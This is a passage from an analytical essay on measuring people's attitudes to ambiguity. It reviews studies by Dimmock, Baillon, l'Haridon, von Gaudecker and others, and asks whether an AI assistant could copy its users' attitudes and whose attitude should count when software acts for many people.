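Matching probabilities avoid this problem by putting the same prize on both sides. In Dimmock and colleagues' procedure, the computer starts with 50 purple balls in the known urn. If the woman picks that urn, the computer cuts the number to 25 and asks again. If she now prefers the unknown urn, the number goes back up, and so on until she says she is indifferent or has answered six times. If she reaches six answers without being indifferent, the computer takes the middle of the remaining range. If the final number is 40 balls, her matching probability is 0.40.

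Their theorem explains why this works. In many theories, the value of a simple bet is the utility of the prize multiplied by a weight for the chance of winning it. When she is indifferent, the utility of €15 appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. Her attitudes to known odds also cancel, because the known urn already reflects them. This leaves only how she treats unknown odds compared with known ones.

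### Three events and their complements

Matching probabilities still reflect beliefs about the odds. With urns, experimenters can usually assume that people think the colours equally likely. But if the woman's matching probability for a rise in the stock market is 0.40, she may simply doubt that the market will rise.

Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found a way to make such beliefs cancel out. In the first version of the paper (2016), students in Rotterdam bet €20 on how the Amsterdam stock index would move during the experiment, which lasted about 25 minutes. The index could fall by more than 0.2 per cent, rise by more than 0.2 per cent, or stay in between. Each student gave matching probabilities for these three events and for their complements, such as "the index does not fall by more than 0.2 per cent".

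Here are invented answers for two people, one who expects the index to rise and one who expects it to fall.

| Event | Expects a rise | Expects a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by more than 0.2% | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Stays in between | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Rises by more than 0.2% | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Does not fall by more than 0.2% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Does not stay in between | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Does not rise by more than 0.2% | 0.45 | 0.73 |

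Let s be the average of the three answers for single events and c the average of the three for complements. The aversion index and the insensitivity index are then

A = 1/2 - (s + c) / 2

L = 1 - 3 × (c - s)

For both people, s is 1/3 and c is 0.567, so A is 0.05 and L is 0.30. They have the same ambiguity attitude even though they disagree about the market.

The beliefs cancel because exactly one of the three events will happen. Whatever probabilities a person assigns, the single events' probabilities add up to 1 and the complements' add up to 2. A neutral person's averages are therefore 1/3 and 2/3, which makes both indices 0. Aversion lowers both averages. Insensitivity brings them closer together, and someone who gave all six events the same matching probability would have an L of 1. An event and its complement are enough to estimate A, though less reliably, while estimating L requires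 at least three events.

*Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) works out which other sets of events have this property. For A, each possible outcome must appear in exactly half of the events. For L, the sizes of the events that contain a given outcome must also add up to the same total for every outcome. The paper's example is a game in which two players each choose one of six effort levels and earn more the better their choices match. One player's uncertainty about the other's choice can then replace the urn, with six events and their six complements.

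The result can depend on how the experimenter divides up the possibilities. In one example, each of the 90 balls in Ellsberg's urn has a number on it, and the 60 black and yellow balls include 30 odd numbers and 30 even ones. If the three events are red, odd but not red, and even but not red, each has a known probability of one third, and a person who dislikes ambiguity will look neutral. If the events are the three colours, the same person will look averse.

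Most of these papers call the aversion index b and the insensitivity index a. The two weights in the scoring rule have the same letters, but the indices and the weights measure different things. Their scales convert as follows.

| Index in the literature | Conversion |
|---|---|
| Aversion, from -1 to 1 (usually b) | A is half of it |
| Insensitivity (usually a) | L is the same number |
| Neutral probability minus matching probability, for one event | A is its average over a balanced set of events |
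| Perceived ambiguity ε and pessimism α in the α-maxmin model | L = ε and A = (α - 1/2) × ε |

L can also fall outside its usual range of 0 to 1. A value below 0 means a person reacts too strongly to changes in likelihood. A value above 1 means she gave likelier events lower matching probabilities on average, which most likely reflects confusion.

The two indices also determine the weights. Under the scoring rule, the matching probability of any uncertain event is a + (1 - a - b) × p, where p is the probability the person gives it. It follows that

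b = A + L / 2

a = L / 2 - A

Both people in the example have a pessimism weight of 0.20 and an optimism weight of 0.10. If A is larger than half of L, then a is negative and the scoring rule cannot represent that person.

L is often the larger part of b, and in the α-maxmin model it measures how much ambiguity a person perceives, which need not be a matter of taste. The number α is the share of the extra weight that goes to the worst case. Baillon and colleagues suggest in their 2016 version that α may be a better candidate than L for a trait that stays with a person across situations. A developer could then base the total extra weight on the AI's evidence and use the principals' α to split it between the worst case and the best.

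### The Dutch survey

Dimmock and colleagues measured ambiguity attitudes in a household panel at Tilburg University that represents the Dutch population. The questions took five minutes on average. For half of the participants, the computer picked one of their choices at random and played it out for a chance to win €15. These payouts totaled €7,650. The other half answered hypothetically. The main results come from 666 of the people who could win money.

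Each person gave matching probabilities for drawing a given colour from an urn with two colours in unknown proportions, a given colour from an urn with ten, and any of the other nine colours from that second urn. An ambiguity-neutral person who thought the colours equally likely would answer 0.50, 0.10 and 0.90.

| | One colour of ten | One colour of two | Nine colours of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answer | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
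| Average answer | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Median answer | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Averse in the first choice | 33.5% | 68.3% | 53.2% |
| Seeking in the first choice | 49.4% | 22.1% | 35.3% |

People were averse to ambiguity when they would probably win and when their chances were even, but more often sought it when they would probably lose. The averages suggest strong reactions when a win was likely or unlikely, but the median answers in those cases are almost neutral, so a minority whose answers were far from neutral must account for much of the gap. Some of them may have answered carelessly, since random answers average about one half, which is too high for an unlikely event and too low for a likely one.

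Dimmock and colleagues find the indices by fitting a straight line to each person's three matching probabilities, plotted against the neutral ones. L is 1 minus the slope, and A is how far the line lies below 0.5 at its midpoint. The average A was 0.06 and the average L was 0.41. These convert to a pessimism weight of about 0.27 and an optimism weight of about 0.15, which puts α at about 0.65. If the photo assistant split its extra weight in that proportion, it would stop deleting near-duplicates once the total passed about 0.05. Most of the average person's pessimism weight comes from insensitivity, since someone with an A of 0 and an L of 0.41 would still have a pessimism weight of 0.205.

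People's answers differed in two main ways, which together explained 83 per cent of the variation and corresponded almost exactly to the two indices. Age, education, income, wealth and the other characteristics in the survey explained at most 5.4 per cent of the variation in either index or in any single answer.

Dimmock and colleagues tested consistency with two further questions. When they raised the known chance to a fifth above a person's own matching probability for the two-colour urn, 19.7 per cent still chose the unknown urn. When they lowered it to a fifth below, 34.1 per cent still chose the known one. A programming error made some of these questions too similar to the person's earlier choice, which inflated both figures.

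Dimmock and colleagues tested whether answers about urns relate to behaviour outside the survey by comparing them with ownership of stocks, which 20.4 per cent of the sample held. Controlling for wealth, income, education, risk aversion, trust and financial literacy, people with an L one standard deviation higher were 2.8 percentage points less likely to own stocks, about the same difference as €23,000 in financial assets. This result is only marginally significant (p = 0.07), though it was stronger with fewer controls. People with a higher L were also less likely to own a private business.

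The aversion index had no clear relation to owning stocks in the sample as a whole. Among the quarter of people who said they didn't know whether stocks, bonds or savings accounts earn the most in the long run, however, an index one standard deviation higher went with an estimated 10.3-point lower chance of owning stocks. This is some evidence that attitudes to urns carry over to other decisions, but it is weakest for aversion, the part of the attitude that advocates of copying usually have in mind. These are also correlations, which could reflect differences between people that the survey did not record.

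### Likely and unlikely, gains and losses

Ellsberg predicted in 1962 that people would prefer unknown odds when winning was unlikely, as when betting on one colour out of ten. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) reviews the experiments that followed. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that people are strongly averse to ambiguity for likely gains, less averse for moderately likely ones, and ambiguity-seeking for unlikely ones. The pattern reverses for losses.

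| | Unlikely | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Often seeking | Averse |
| Loss | Often averse | Often seeking |

Insensitivity can produce all four cases. If a person treats every unknown chance as closer to 50 per cent than it is, an unlikely prize looks better to her and a likely prize looks worse. An unlikely loss looks more threatening, so she avoids the gamble, and a likely loss looks less certain, so she is willing to take it. Overall, people seek ambiguity about losses more often than they avoid it.

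*Ambiguity Attitudes and Economic Behavior* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2013) surveyed more than 3,000 Americans using similar urns and $15 prizes. It classed 51 per cent as ambiguity averse, 12 per cent as neutral and 37 per cent as seeking. Again, most people sought ambiguity when the event was unlikely and avoided it when the event was likely. Here aversion itself did go with owning stocks less often, as one standard deviation more of it went with a 15 per cent lower chance of being in the stock market. People with a higher L were more likely to have insurance, which makes sense if they give too much weight to unlikely accidents.

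In *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2017), Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann measured attitudes to gains, losses and bets that mixed the two, over several ranges of likelihood. They found the usual aversion for gains of moderate likelihood, but mostly neutrality or ambiguity seeking when bets involved losses or lower likelihoods. In the working paper, *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015), which had more than 500 participants, they concluded that aversion was "the exception, not the rule".

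How common ambiguity aversion seems therefore depends largely on which bets the experimenter includes. Most people are averse when offered even chances of winning a prize, as Ellsberg found, but aversion appears in a much smaller share of choices when the questions are spread evenly over likely and unlikely gains and losses. A developer who measured only even-chance gains and applied the result to every bet would make the AI more cautious than most people are.

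The photo archive is a case of an unlikely loss, because the family probably doesn't treasure every picture but would suffer badly if they did. In the four-part pattern, ambiguity aversion is common for unlikely losses, but the findings of Kocher and colleagues make this less certain. Data on such losses are also scarce, because experimenters seldom make people lose their own money, and Dimmock and colleagues say this is even harder to do in a household survey than in a laboratory.

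Very unlikely events are a further problem. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues advise experimenters to use events that a neutral person would give a probability between 0.05 and 0.95, because choices about more extreme events are too irregular for the indices to describe. The scoring rule has no such limits. If an AI used the average Dutch weights to judge a bet with a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying off, it would value the bet as highly as a known chance of about 0.15, and nothing in the survey suggests that people would pay so much for it. For the same reason, the AI would give a weight of 0.27 to a terrible hypothesis with a probability of one in a million, provided the hypothesis was on its list. Copying people's attitudes to remote disasters would therefore mean extending a straight line well past the data that support it.

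These are all averages. In *Off the charts*, a study of 30 countries, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) stress that individuals vary widely around them.

### What distorts the numbers

People may avoid the unknown urn because they suspect that the experimenter has filled it with losing balls. Dimmock and colleagues guarded against this in the Dutch survey by letting people change the winning colour, which only about 1 per cent did. The panel's organisers also had a long record of paying people what they had won. A person who feared cheating would have given a low matching probability to every bet on the unknown urn, but many people gave a matching probability above the neutral 0.10 to a bet on one colour out of ten. Betting on a stock index removes the suspicion, since no experimenter can rig the market. This may partly explain why the Rotterdam students showed no aversion to ambiguity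 on average. Without time pressure, their A was about -0.035, which is slightly ambiguity-seeking.

All these methods show a person a known chance next to the unknown one, and the comparison itself may make her wary. Psychologists have argued that people avoid unknown odds mainly when they feel incompetent, which fits the Dutch finding that ambiguity aversion kept people out of the stock market only if they were unsure about investments. If so, someone who sees two urns side by side may show more aversion than she would when facing a single unclear decision. The family with the photo archive has no known chance to compare with its unknown one. But Trautmann and van de Kuilen found mixed evidence on what strengthens or weakens ambiguity attitudes, so we don't know how large any correction should be.

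Prizes in these studies are small, usually about €15 or €20. In many theories the size doesn't matter, because the prize cancels out of the matching probability, but in others it does. The smooth model, for example, describes a person who considers each possible composition of the urn, applies a curve that makes the bad ones count for more, and then averages. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues show that in this model the aversion index is roughly the curvature multiplied by how widely the possible odds vary, and that it can change with the size of the prize. An attitude measured with a €15 prize might therefore be a poor guide to how the same person would treat ambiguity when their wedding photographs are at stake.

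In the same model, A can change while a person's taste stays the same. Suppose she thinks every share of purple balls from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, and her A is 0.08. If she learns that the share lies between 25 and 75 per cent, the variance of the share falls by three quarters, and her A falls to about 0.02.

Measured ambiguity attitudes also depend on whether people can win real money. The Dutch participants who answered hypothetically had an average A of 0.035, compared with 0.06 for those who could win money, and the gap came almost entirely from people with little education. In the hypothetical group, less trusting people appeared more averse to ambiguity, and the answers rarely predicted financial decisions. The warning by Clatterbuck and colleagues about hypothetical bets therefore applies to unknown odds too.

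Paying people for one randomly chosen answer can remove the reason to avoid the unknown urn for anyone who thinks about the questions together. Suppose a person bets on purple in one question and on yellow in another, both from the unknown urn, and a coin toss decides which bet counts. Her chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn holds. Researchers therefore have to assume that people consider each question separately. When a computer adjusts each question to the last answer, a person could also pretend to like the unknown urn so that the computer would offer her a known urn with better odds. Dimmock and colleagues doubt that many people did this, because it would have shown up most in the last question, where they found strong aversion. Showing all the known chances at once in a list, as the Rotterdam experiment did, removes the incentive to pretend.

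That experiment also gave some of its 104 students only 25 seconds for each choice. The time limit had no detectable effect on A, but it raised the average L from about 0.15 to 0.34. If a photo assistant copied the average unhurried student, it would have a b of 0.04 and an a of 0.11. Deleting the near-duplicates would then score about 3.2 against 3 for moving them, so the assistant would delete them. With the hurried students' L and the same A, b would be 0.135 and a would be 0.205. Deleting would then score about -0.4, so the assistant would move them instead.

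## How much people differ, and how much of it is noise

An average attitude is a poor guide to any one person. An average aversion index of 0.06 could come from a population where everyone is slightly averse, or from one where many people are strongly averse and many others prefer unknown odds. A developer who wants to copy each principal's attitude needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and how much of the difference between two people would remain if they answered the questions again.

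### Students in thirty countries

L'Haridon and colleagues ran the same experiment with 2,939 university students in 30 countries in 2011 and 2012. Each student saw two urns. The "transparent" urn held eight balls numbered 1 to 8. The balls in the "opaque" urn also had numbers from 1 to 8, but some numbers might be missing and others repeated. A typical bet paid €20, converted to local prices, if a ball drawn from the urn was numbered 1 or 2. The students chose between each bet and a series of sure amounts, which showed the sure amount they valued as much as the bet.

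The ambiguity premium measures aversion as the value a student puts on a bet on the transparent urn minus the value they put on the same bet on the opaque urn, divided by the prize. With a €20 prize, a student who values the two bets at €8 and €6 has a premium of 0.10. For losses, the students started with €20 and could lose all of it.

For gains, students in every country were ambiguity-averse on average, with an overall premium of about 0.08. For losses, the premium was only about 0.03; students in Peru, Tunisia and the United Kingdom were close to neutral, and those in Nigeria sought ambiguity. Unlike most earlier researchers, l'Haridon and colleagues found little sign that people seek ambiguity when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. One reason may be that the students priced the two urns in separate parts of the experiment and never compared them side by side.

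Students in richer countries were more averse to ambiguity for gains. Eleven national characteristics, including income, inequality, legal history and latitude, explained 85 per cent of the differences between countries for gains and 45 per cent for losses, but those figures are less impressive because the model covered only thirty countries. Differences between countries also made up less than 1 per cent of all the variation in the data, so an AI would learn almost nothing about a user's attitude from her nationality.

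Other personal facts hardly help predict a person's attitude to ambiguity either. About 16 per cent of the variation was between individuals. Sex, age, grades, subject of study and answers to a questionnaire on cultural attitudes explained 2.7 per cent of those differences for gains and 3.6 per cent for losses. Women were more averse to ambiguity than men for gains but not for losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggested demographic averages as a starting point for copying attitudes to risk, but for ambiguity such averages would be little better than one number for everybody.

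The other 84 per cent of the variation was between the same person's answers to different bets. The chance of winning explained 19 per cent of this variation for gains and 10.5 per cent for losses, in models that let people react to it differently. Similar models explained about 75 per cent when l'Haridon and colleagues applied them to the prices of bets with known odds. They conclude that the ambiguity data contain "massive amounts of noise".

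The comparison with risk is somewhat unfair. Any sensible person pays much more for a 7 in 8 chance of €20 than for a 1 in 8 chance, so the chance of winning is bound to explain much of the variation in prices. An ambiguity premium need not change with the chance of winning. Better evidence of noise comes from bets that were nearly repeats. Two pairs of urns both offered a 1 in 8 chance of €20, but one pair otherwise paid nothing and the other paid €5. The correlation between a student's premiums for these two bets was only 0.24, compared with 0.53 for similar bets with a 7 in 8 chance.

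The premium is noisy partly because it is the difference between two prices, each with its own error. If a student's price for any bet varies randomly by about €2 from one occasion to the next, the difference between two such prices varies by about €2.80, while the average premium is less than €1.70. The prices themselves were steadier than the premium, with correlations of about 0.44 and 0.69 for the same near-repeats. Matching probabilities avoid the subtraction, but l'Haridon and colleagues think they only lessen the problem. In an American survey that used them, 42 per cent of the answers to consistency checks were inconsistent.

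The students took part only once, so the experiment could not show whether the unexplained differences between them were noise or lasting traits unrelated to age, sex or education. Telling the two apart requires measuring the same people several times.

### The same people six times

In *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025) measured the ambiguity attitudes of 2,177 Dutch adults who made financial decisions for their households. They ran six sessions, six months apart, from November 2018 to May 2021. In each session, people could win €20 by betting on what €1,000 invested in the Amsterdam stock index would be worth six months later. There were seven events to bet on. Three were that the investment would be worth more than €1,100, less than €950, or something in between, three were the opposites of these, and the last was that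 it would be worth more than €1,000. For each event, people made three or four choices, which narrowed down their matching probability.

Some answers cannot reflect any sensible attitude. An investment worth more than €1,100 is also worth more than €1,000, so nobody should prefer a bet on the first event to a bet on the second. Under this rule, called set monotonicity, an event's matching probability must be at least as high as that of any event it contains. Each session allowed eight such comparisons. People broke the rule in 14 per cent of them, and in a typical session 55 per cent of people broke it at least once.

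People sometimes ranked an event below another event that it includes, and they did so more often when the two seemed closer in likelihood. They thought the investment would have been worth €1,100 or less in 69 per cent of past half-years, between €950 and €1,100 in 47 per cent, and under €950 in 22 per cent. They ranked "€1,100 or less" below "between €950 and €1,100" 24 per cent of the time, but below "under €950" only 10 per cent of the time. Random error would produce this pattern, because a small slip is enough to reverse two answers that should be close together.

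Von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore estimated three numbers for each person: A, L and the typical size of the person's random errors. Their model assumes that a matching probability is a straight-line function of the person's belief, plus an error. Without the error term, erratic answers look like insensitivity to likelihood. The usual index formulas gave a median L of 0.82 and a value above 1 for a quarter of the sample, while the model gave a median of 0.60. The model's estimates were also better at predicting choices it had not been fitted to. But it estimates six quantities for each session (the three numbers and three beliefs) from seven matching probabilities, so a single session's estimates are bound to be rough.

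The table shows how widely people differed in one session, and how widely they differed when the model assumed that each person's attitude stayed the same across all her sessions.

| Position in the sample | A, one session | L, one session | A, all sessions | L, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | -0.22 | 0.08 | -0.13 | 0.15 |
| 25th percentile | -0.06 | 0.34 | -0.03 | 0.35 |
| Median | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
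| 75th percentile | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 95th percentile | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.85 |

The median person is only slightly averse to ambiguity (A = 0.028) but responds weakly to changes in likelihood, and more than a quarter of people seek ambiguity on average. People differ less when all the sessions are combined, so some of the variation in a single session is error. They still differ widely, so a single attitude copied from the median would be wrong for most users.

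### Four types

Von Gaudecker and colleagues summarised the differences with an algorithm that sorts people into groups with similar values of A, L and error size. They chose to use four groups.

| | Near neutral | Averse | Seeking | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 30% | 27% | 23% | 20% |
| A | 0.00 | 0.15 | -0.05 | 0.04 |
| L | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Typical error in a matching probability | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
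| Higher education | 56% | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Numeracy (0 is average, in standard deviations) | 0.63 | -0.20 | 0.05 | -0.72 |
| Average age | 54 | 55 | 57 | 65 |

These types behave quite differently. Suppose each person chooses between betting on an event she thinks has a 75 per cent chance and taking a known 75 per cent chance of the same prize. By the model's estimates, the near-neutral type picks the uncertain event 31 per cent of the time, the seeking type 24 per cent and the averse type about 1 per cent. When both chances are 25 per cent, even the averse type picks the uncertain event more than half the time, and the seeking type nearly always does.

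The number of groups is a matter of judgment. One statistical criterion favoured three groups and another favoured fourteen. With three, the ambiguity-seeking group was merged into the others. The groups have no sharp boundaries, so a person near the edge of one may have more in common with nearby people in another than with others in her own.

The type a person belongs to predicts their behaviour outside the survey. People of the averse type were 23 percentage points less likely than near-neutral ones to own risky assets such as shares. The gap fell to 8 points when von Gaudecker and colleagues controlled for wealth, education, numeracy, risk aversion and other differences. That is still a large gap, since only a fifth of the sample owned such assets.

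Education and numeracy separate the near-neutral type from the erratic type much more clearly than they separate the ambiguity-averse from the ambiguity-seeking. Similarly, in *Online Appendix Accompanying* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2022), the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, personal characteristics explained 29 per cent of the variation in the size of people's errors and 11 per cent of the variation in L, but only 2.5 per cent of the variation in A. Numeracy is therefore a fair guide to how consistently people answer and how well they track likelihood, but a poor guide to whether they like or dislike ambiguity.

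Other evidence on education is mixed. Von Gaudecker and colleagues note that one American survey found a higher L among the better educated, the opposite of their own result. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) reports that, in another sample, people who scored high on a cognitive reflection test tended to be more ambiguity averse, while other characteristics made no clear difference. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the cognitive reflection result concerns weak aversion, which normally includes neutrality. In that sample, 44 per cent of the subjects were weakly averse but only 26 per cent were strictly averse. Some of the high scorers may therefore have been neutral.

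Copying is a problem for people of the erratic type. Their estimated A is 0.04, but their errors are so large that we can infer little from their choices about any attitude they may have. They are also the oldest and least numerate group, so if a developer matched each user's AI to that user's measured attitude, the people served worst would be those least able to notice that the setting is wrong.

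### Why the correlation is 0.25 and the corrected figure 0.95

Von Gaudecker and colleagues used a person's A from one of the first three sessions to predict her A in one of the last three, and the coefficient was 0.25. For L it was 0.36. Because the spread of A and L barely changed over time, these coefficients are roughly correlations, and they are low. The correlations for measures of risk aversion are about as low, between 0.13 and 0.48 in large studies.

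A low correlation between two measurements of the same attitude can arise because people's attitudes change or because noise hides a stable attitude. Noise can also hide the link between attitudes to ambiguity and to two-stage lotteries. A third measurement can tell the two explanations apart. For example, suppose a group of adults is weighed on a scale that is wrong by up to 20 kilos, at random, each time. If the scale's error is the only reason their readings change, Monday's readings will correlate about as strongly with next year's as with Tuesday's.

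The correction divides the correlation between an early session and a late one by the correlation between two early sessions. If attitudes drifted, the early-late correlation would be weaker and the ratio would fall below 1. The ratio was 0.95 for A and 0.97 for L, neither distinguishable from 1. The ratio for A is near 1 because, in the raw numbers in the appendix, the three correlations among early sessions and the nine between an early session and a late one both average about 0.27.

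The 0.95 figure shows that whatever part of A lasts from one session to the next also lasts for two years. It doesn't measure accuracy, because it is compatible with any amount of noise as long as the noise is independent between sessions. That noise includes temporary attitudes as well as slips of the finger. If a woman felt gloomy one evening and avoided every unknown chance, that was her attitude at the time, but the correction removes it as error because it had gone six months later.

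For a single person, the relevant figure is the low one, the average correlation of 0.28 between any two sessions for A. Roughly 28 per cent of the variation between people in one session reflects lasting differences. If a woman's first session gives an A of 0.20, the best estimate of her lasting A is about 0.08, which is 28 per cent of the way from the population average of 0.034 to her own result. If the errors and the true attitudes both follow a bell curve, her lasting A could plausibly be anywhere from -0.06 to 0.22, and there is about a one in eight chance that she is not averse. A man whose first session gives -0.05, which looks like ambiguity seeking, is slightly more likely to be averse than not.

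First sessions may be the least informative. The first session, in November 2018, has correlations of 0.17 to 0.26 with the later ones, while the last two sessions have a correlation of 0.44. Perhaps people understood the questions better with practice, or the least careful participants dropped out. A developer who asks new users only once, at installation, may therefore be relying on the weakest evidence.

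### From the stock market to the weather

An AI would mostly face decisions unrelated to the stock market, so it also matters whether an attitude carries over from one subject to another. In November 2019 the Dutch participants answered a second set of questions about whether the coming winter would be warmer or colder than the average of the previous five winters. For these questions, the correction for measurement error used their stock market answers from other sessions.

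| | Raw coefficient, stock market to climate | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| L | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Size of errors | 0.51 | 0.83 |

After correction, a person whose lasting A for the stock market is 0.10 above average is expected to have an A for the climate about 0.10 above average too. Her L carries over only partly. Von Gaudecker and colleagues take this as evidence that A is a general preference, while L depends on how much ambiguity a person perceives in a given subject. If so, information should change L more than A, and they cite an experiment by Baillon, Bleichrodt, Keskin and others that fits this prediction.

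Oddly, the raw figure for A is much higher between people's attitudes to weather bets and share bets on the same day (0.69) than between their attitudes to share bets six months apart (0.25). Some of what the correction removes must therefore affect all of a person's answers in one sitting, such as her mood or her way of reading the questions. Asking her twice as many questions on the same evening would not remove it.

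A coefficient near 1 is also consistent with attitudes specific to one topic. Someone might have a lasting dislike of betting on the weather that her answers about shares do not predict. The participants answered the climate questions only once, so nobody can separate such a dislike from noise.

Von Gaudecker and colleagues cite similar results from about 300 Dutch investors, who answered questions on four investments: a familiar company's shares, the Amsterdam index, a worldwide share index and Bitcoin. Their aversion to ambiguity in all four came mostly from one underlying trait. Their L varied much more between investments and was lowest for the familiar company. The correlations for L were 0.16 or 0.45, depending on whether the calculation included people who broke set monotonicity. Repeated measures of aversion had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, which looks far more reliable than the panel's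 0.28. But the investors answered everything in one survey, so here too the single sitting may have raised the correlations.

Older evidence from psychology seems to conflict with the idea that a person's attitude to ambiguity is a general trait. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who feel knowledgeable about a subject would rather bet on their own judgment than on a chance event they consider equally likely. When they feel ignorant, they prefer the chance event. People who knew a lot about politics and little about football preferred bets on politics to bets on chance, and bets on chance to bets on football. Football experts did the reverse. This suggests that the same person can be ambiguity averse on one subject and ambiguity seeking on another.

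The Dutch data contain a trace of this. With stock market A held constant, people who rated their understanding of climate change as very good had a climate A about 0.045 lower than people who rated it as very poor. This gap is larger than the median person's aversion. How threatened people felt by climate change made no detectable difference.

The two findings are compatible if people keep roughly the same position relative to others while each person's attitude shifts with how competent they feel. A very averse woman would then be more averse than most people about both shares and the weather, but her aversion to either would be weaker if she knew the subject well. The evidence comes from bets with small prizes on a few subjects. Von Gaudecker and colleagues mention health, housing and jobs as areas that still need study, where people have far more at stake than €20.

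### What it would cost to measure one person

There does seem to be something to copy, since most people have a lasting A that carries over at least from shares to the weather. But it is hard to find out what a person's A is. If the errors in different sessions are unrelated, one can calculate how much several sessions would help from the average correlations in the appendix (0.28 for A and 0.37 for L).

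| Sessions | Questions | Share of variation in A that is lasting | Share for L | Margin of error for one person's A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 to 28 | 28% | 37% | ±0.14 |
| 2 | 42 to 56 | 44% | 54% | ±0.12 |
| 6 | 126 to 168 | 70% | 78% | ±0.09 |
| 10 | 210 to 280 | 80% | 85% | ±0.08 |

After six sessions, a developer could usually tell a typical member of the averse type, with an A of 0.15, from a neutral person. But even after ten sessions, the margin of error would be more than twice the median person's A. The sessions would also have to be on different days, and nobody knows how far apart. Six months was enough in the Dutch panel, but ten sessions at that interval would take four and a half years. A week might be enough if the main disturbance is a person's mood that evening, but it would make the measurement look more reliable than it is if people remember their previous answers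 and repeat them.

Real prizes add to the cost. If a user won €20 in half of her sessions, ten sessions would cost the developer €100. Cavatorta and Schröder (2019), in *Measuring ambiguity preferences*, report that one American survey paid out $23,850, and they offer a cheaper five-item module. One item is a hypothetical series of choices between urns, and the other four are statements that people agree or disagree with. They chose the items that best predicted the same people's choices in a paid urn task, then checked the prediction on a second group. The module is practical for a new user, but it can be no better than the task it imitates, and it does not measure L.

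A developer could accept less precision and sort users into a few types, as Clatterbuck and colleagues propose for risk. Sorting takes fewer sessions than measuring each person precisely, and confusing neighbouring types does limited harm. It would still leave out the fifth of people whose answers are mostly noise, for whom the developer would have to use an average or some standard not based on their choices. Anyone measured only once is in nearly the same position, because about three-quarters of the estimate of her A comes from the population average and a quarter from her own answers.

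## Whose attitude counts when many people are affected

Even if a developer could measure one user's attitude perfectly, they would still have to decide whose attitude counts, because the same software usually acts for many people. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent decides on people's behalf, but it is often unclear which people. It could represent the individual user, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or the designers and regulators who control how every copy behaves. Thoma argues that the agent should take different attitudes to risk in these two cases.

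### Averaging over many gambles

In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, it will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. If all lives count equally, the second has the higher expected value, 1.5 lives against 1. Thoma thinks many people would still choose the first after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. An agent that stands in for such a person should choose it too.

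A designer has to settle many such cases at once. Suppose there are 100 of them, and the rescues at the second accident succeed or fail independently. Always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the rescues succeed, which has a probability of about 0.04 per cent. Always going to the second is therefore almost certain to save more lives. Thoma concludes that an agent standing in for designers or regulators should be risk neutral in each single case.

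The averages settle faster when the bold option is much better. Thoma considers a second accident in which the bold option has only a 34 per cent chance of saving three people, an average of 1.02 lives. After 100 of these cases, the bolder rule still has about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100 people, and that chance falls to 1 per cent only after roughly 27,000 cases. The argument for neutrality is therefore much stronger for a company with millions of cars on the road than for one that sells a few dozen rescue systems.

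Sometimes the two points of view agree. If every car owner would choose a selfish setting but would prefer everyone to have an altruistic one, owners have their own reasons to accept a mandatory altruistic setting. In the rescue cases, however, no team's result affects any other team's, so a cautious user has no reason of their own to welcome the designer's neutrality.

Thoma does not decide whether users' or designers' attitudes should count. Users are closer to the harm, may feel responsible for it, and disagree reasonably about risk, so it seems right to leave the choice to them. But a designer who gives each user a cautious agent knows that more people will almost certainly die overall. It also seems unfair to blame designers for the total deaths that result from users' caution, or to blame users for a gamble that makes sense only across thousands of cases.

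### Errors that every copy shares

Thoma's argument assumes that the agent knows precise probabilities and that the gambles are independent. Both assumptions may fail for an AI that is unsure what people value. If it has misunderstood how people in general feel about their photographs, every copy makes the same mistake, so its gambles are not independent.

In the photo archive example, deleting the near-duplicates is worth 10, 8 or -40, and moving them to a folder is worth 3. The table gives the chance that deleting is worse in total than moving, for different numbers of families. In the middle column, each family's wishes are drawn independently, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the last column, all the families want the same thing, but the AI does not know what it is.

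| Families | Separate wishes | Shared wishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 10% |

With separate wishes, the risk rises at first, because two unlucky families out of ten are enough to outweigh the gains of the other eight, but it almost disappears as more families are added. With shared wishes, the risk stays at 10 per cent however many families there are, and the possible loss grows with each new family.

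*A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion* (Halevy and Feltkamp, 2005) traces ambiguity aversion to repeated bets on one unknown urn, and acting on wishes that many people share resembles making such bets. They win as much on average as bets on an evenly mixed urn, but their results are more spread out, which puts off a risk-averse person even if she has no ambiguity aversion. The same is true of bets on different urns if there is any positive correlation between their mixtures. She should pay only a limited amount to avoid the spread. With two $100 draws, and every mixture equally likely, she would rather bet on red from the unknown urns than from known ones with fewer than 43 red balls in 100.

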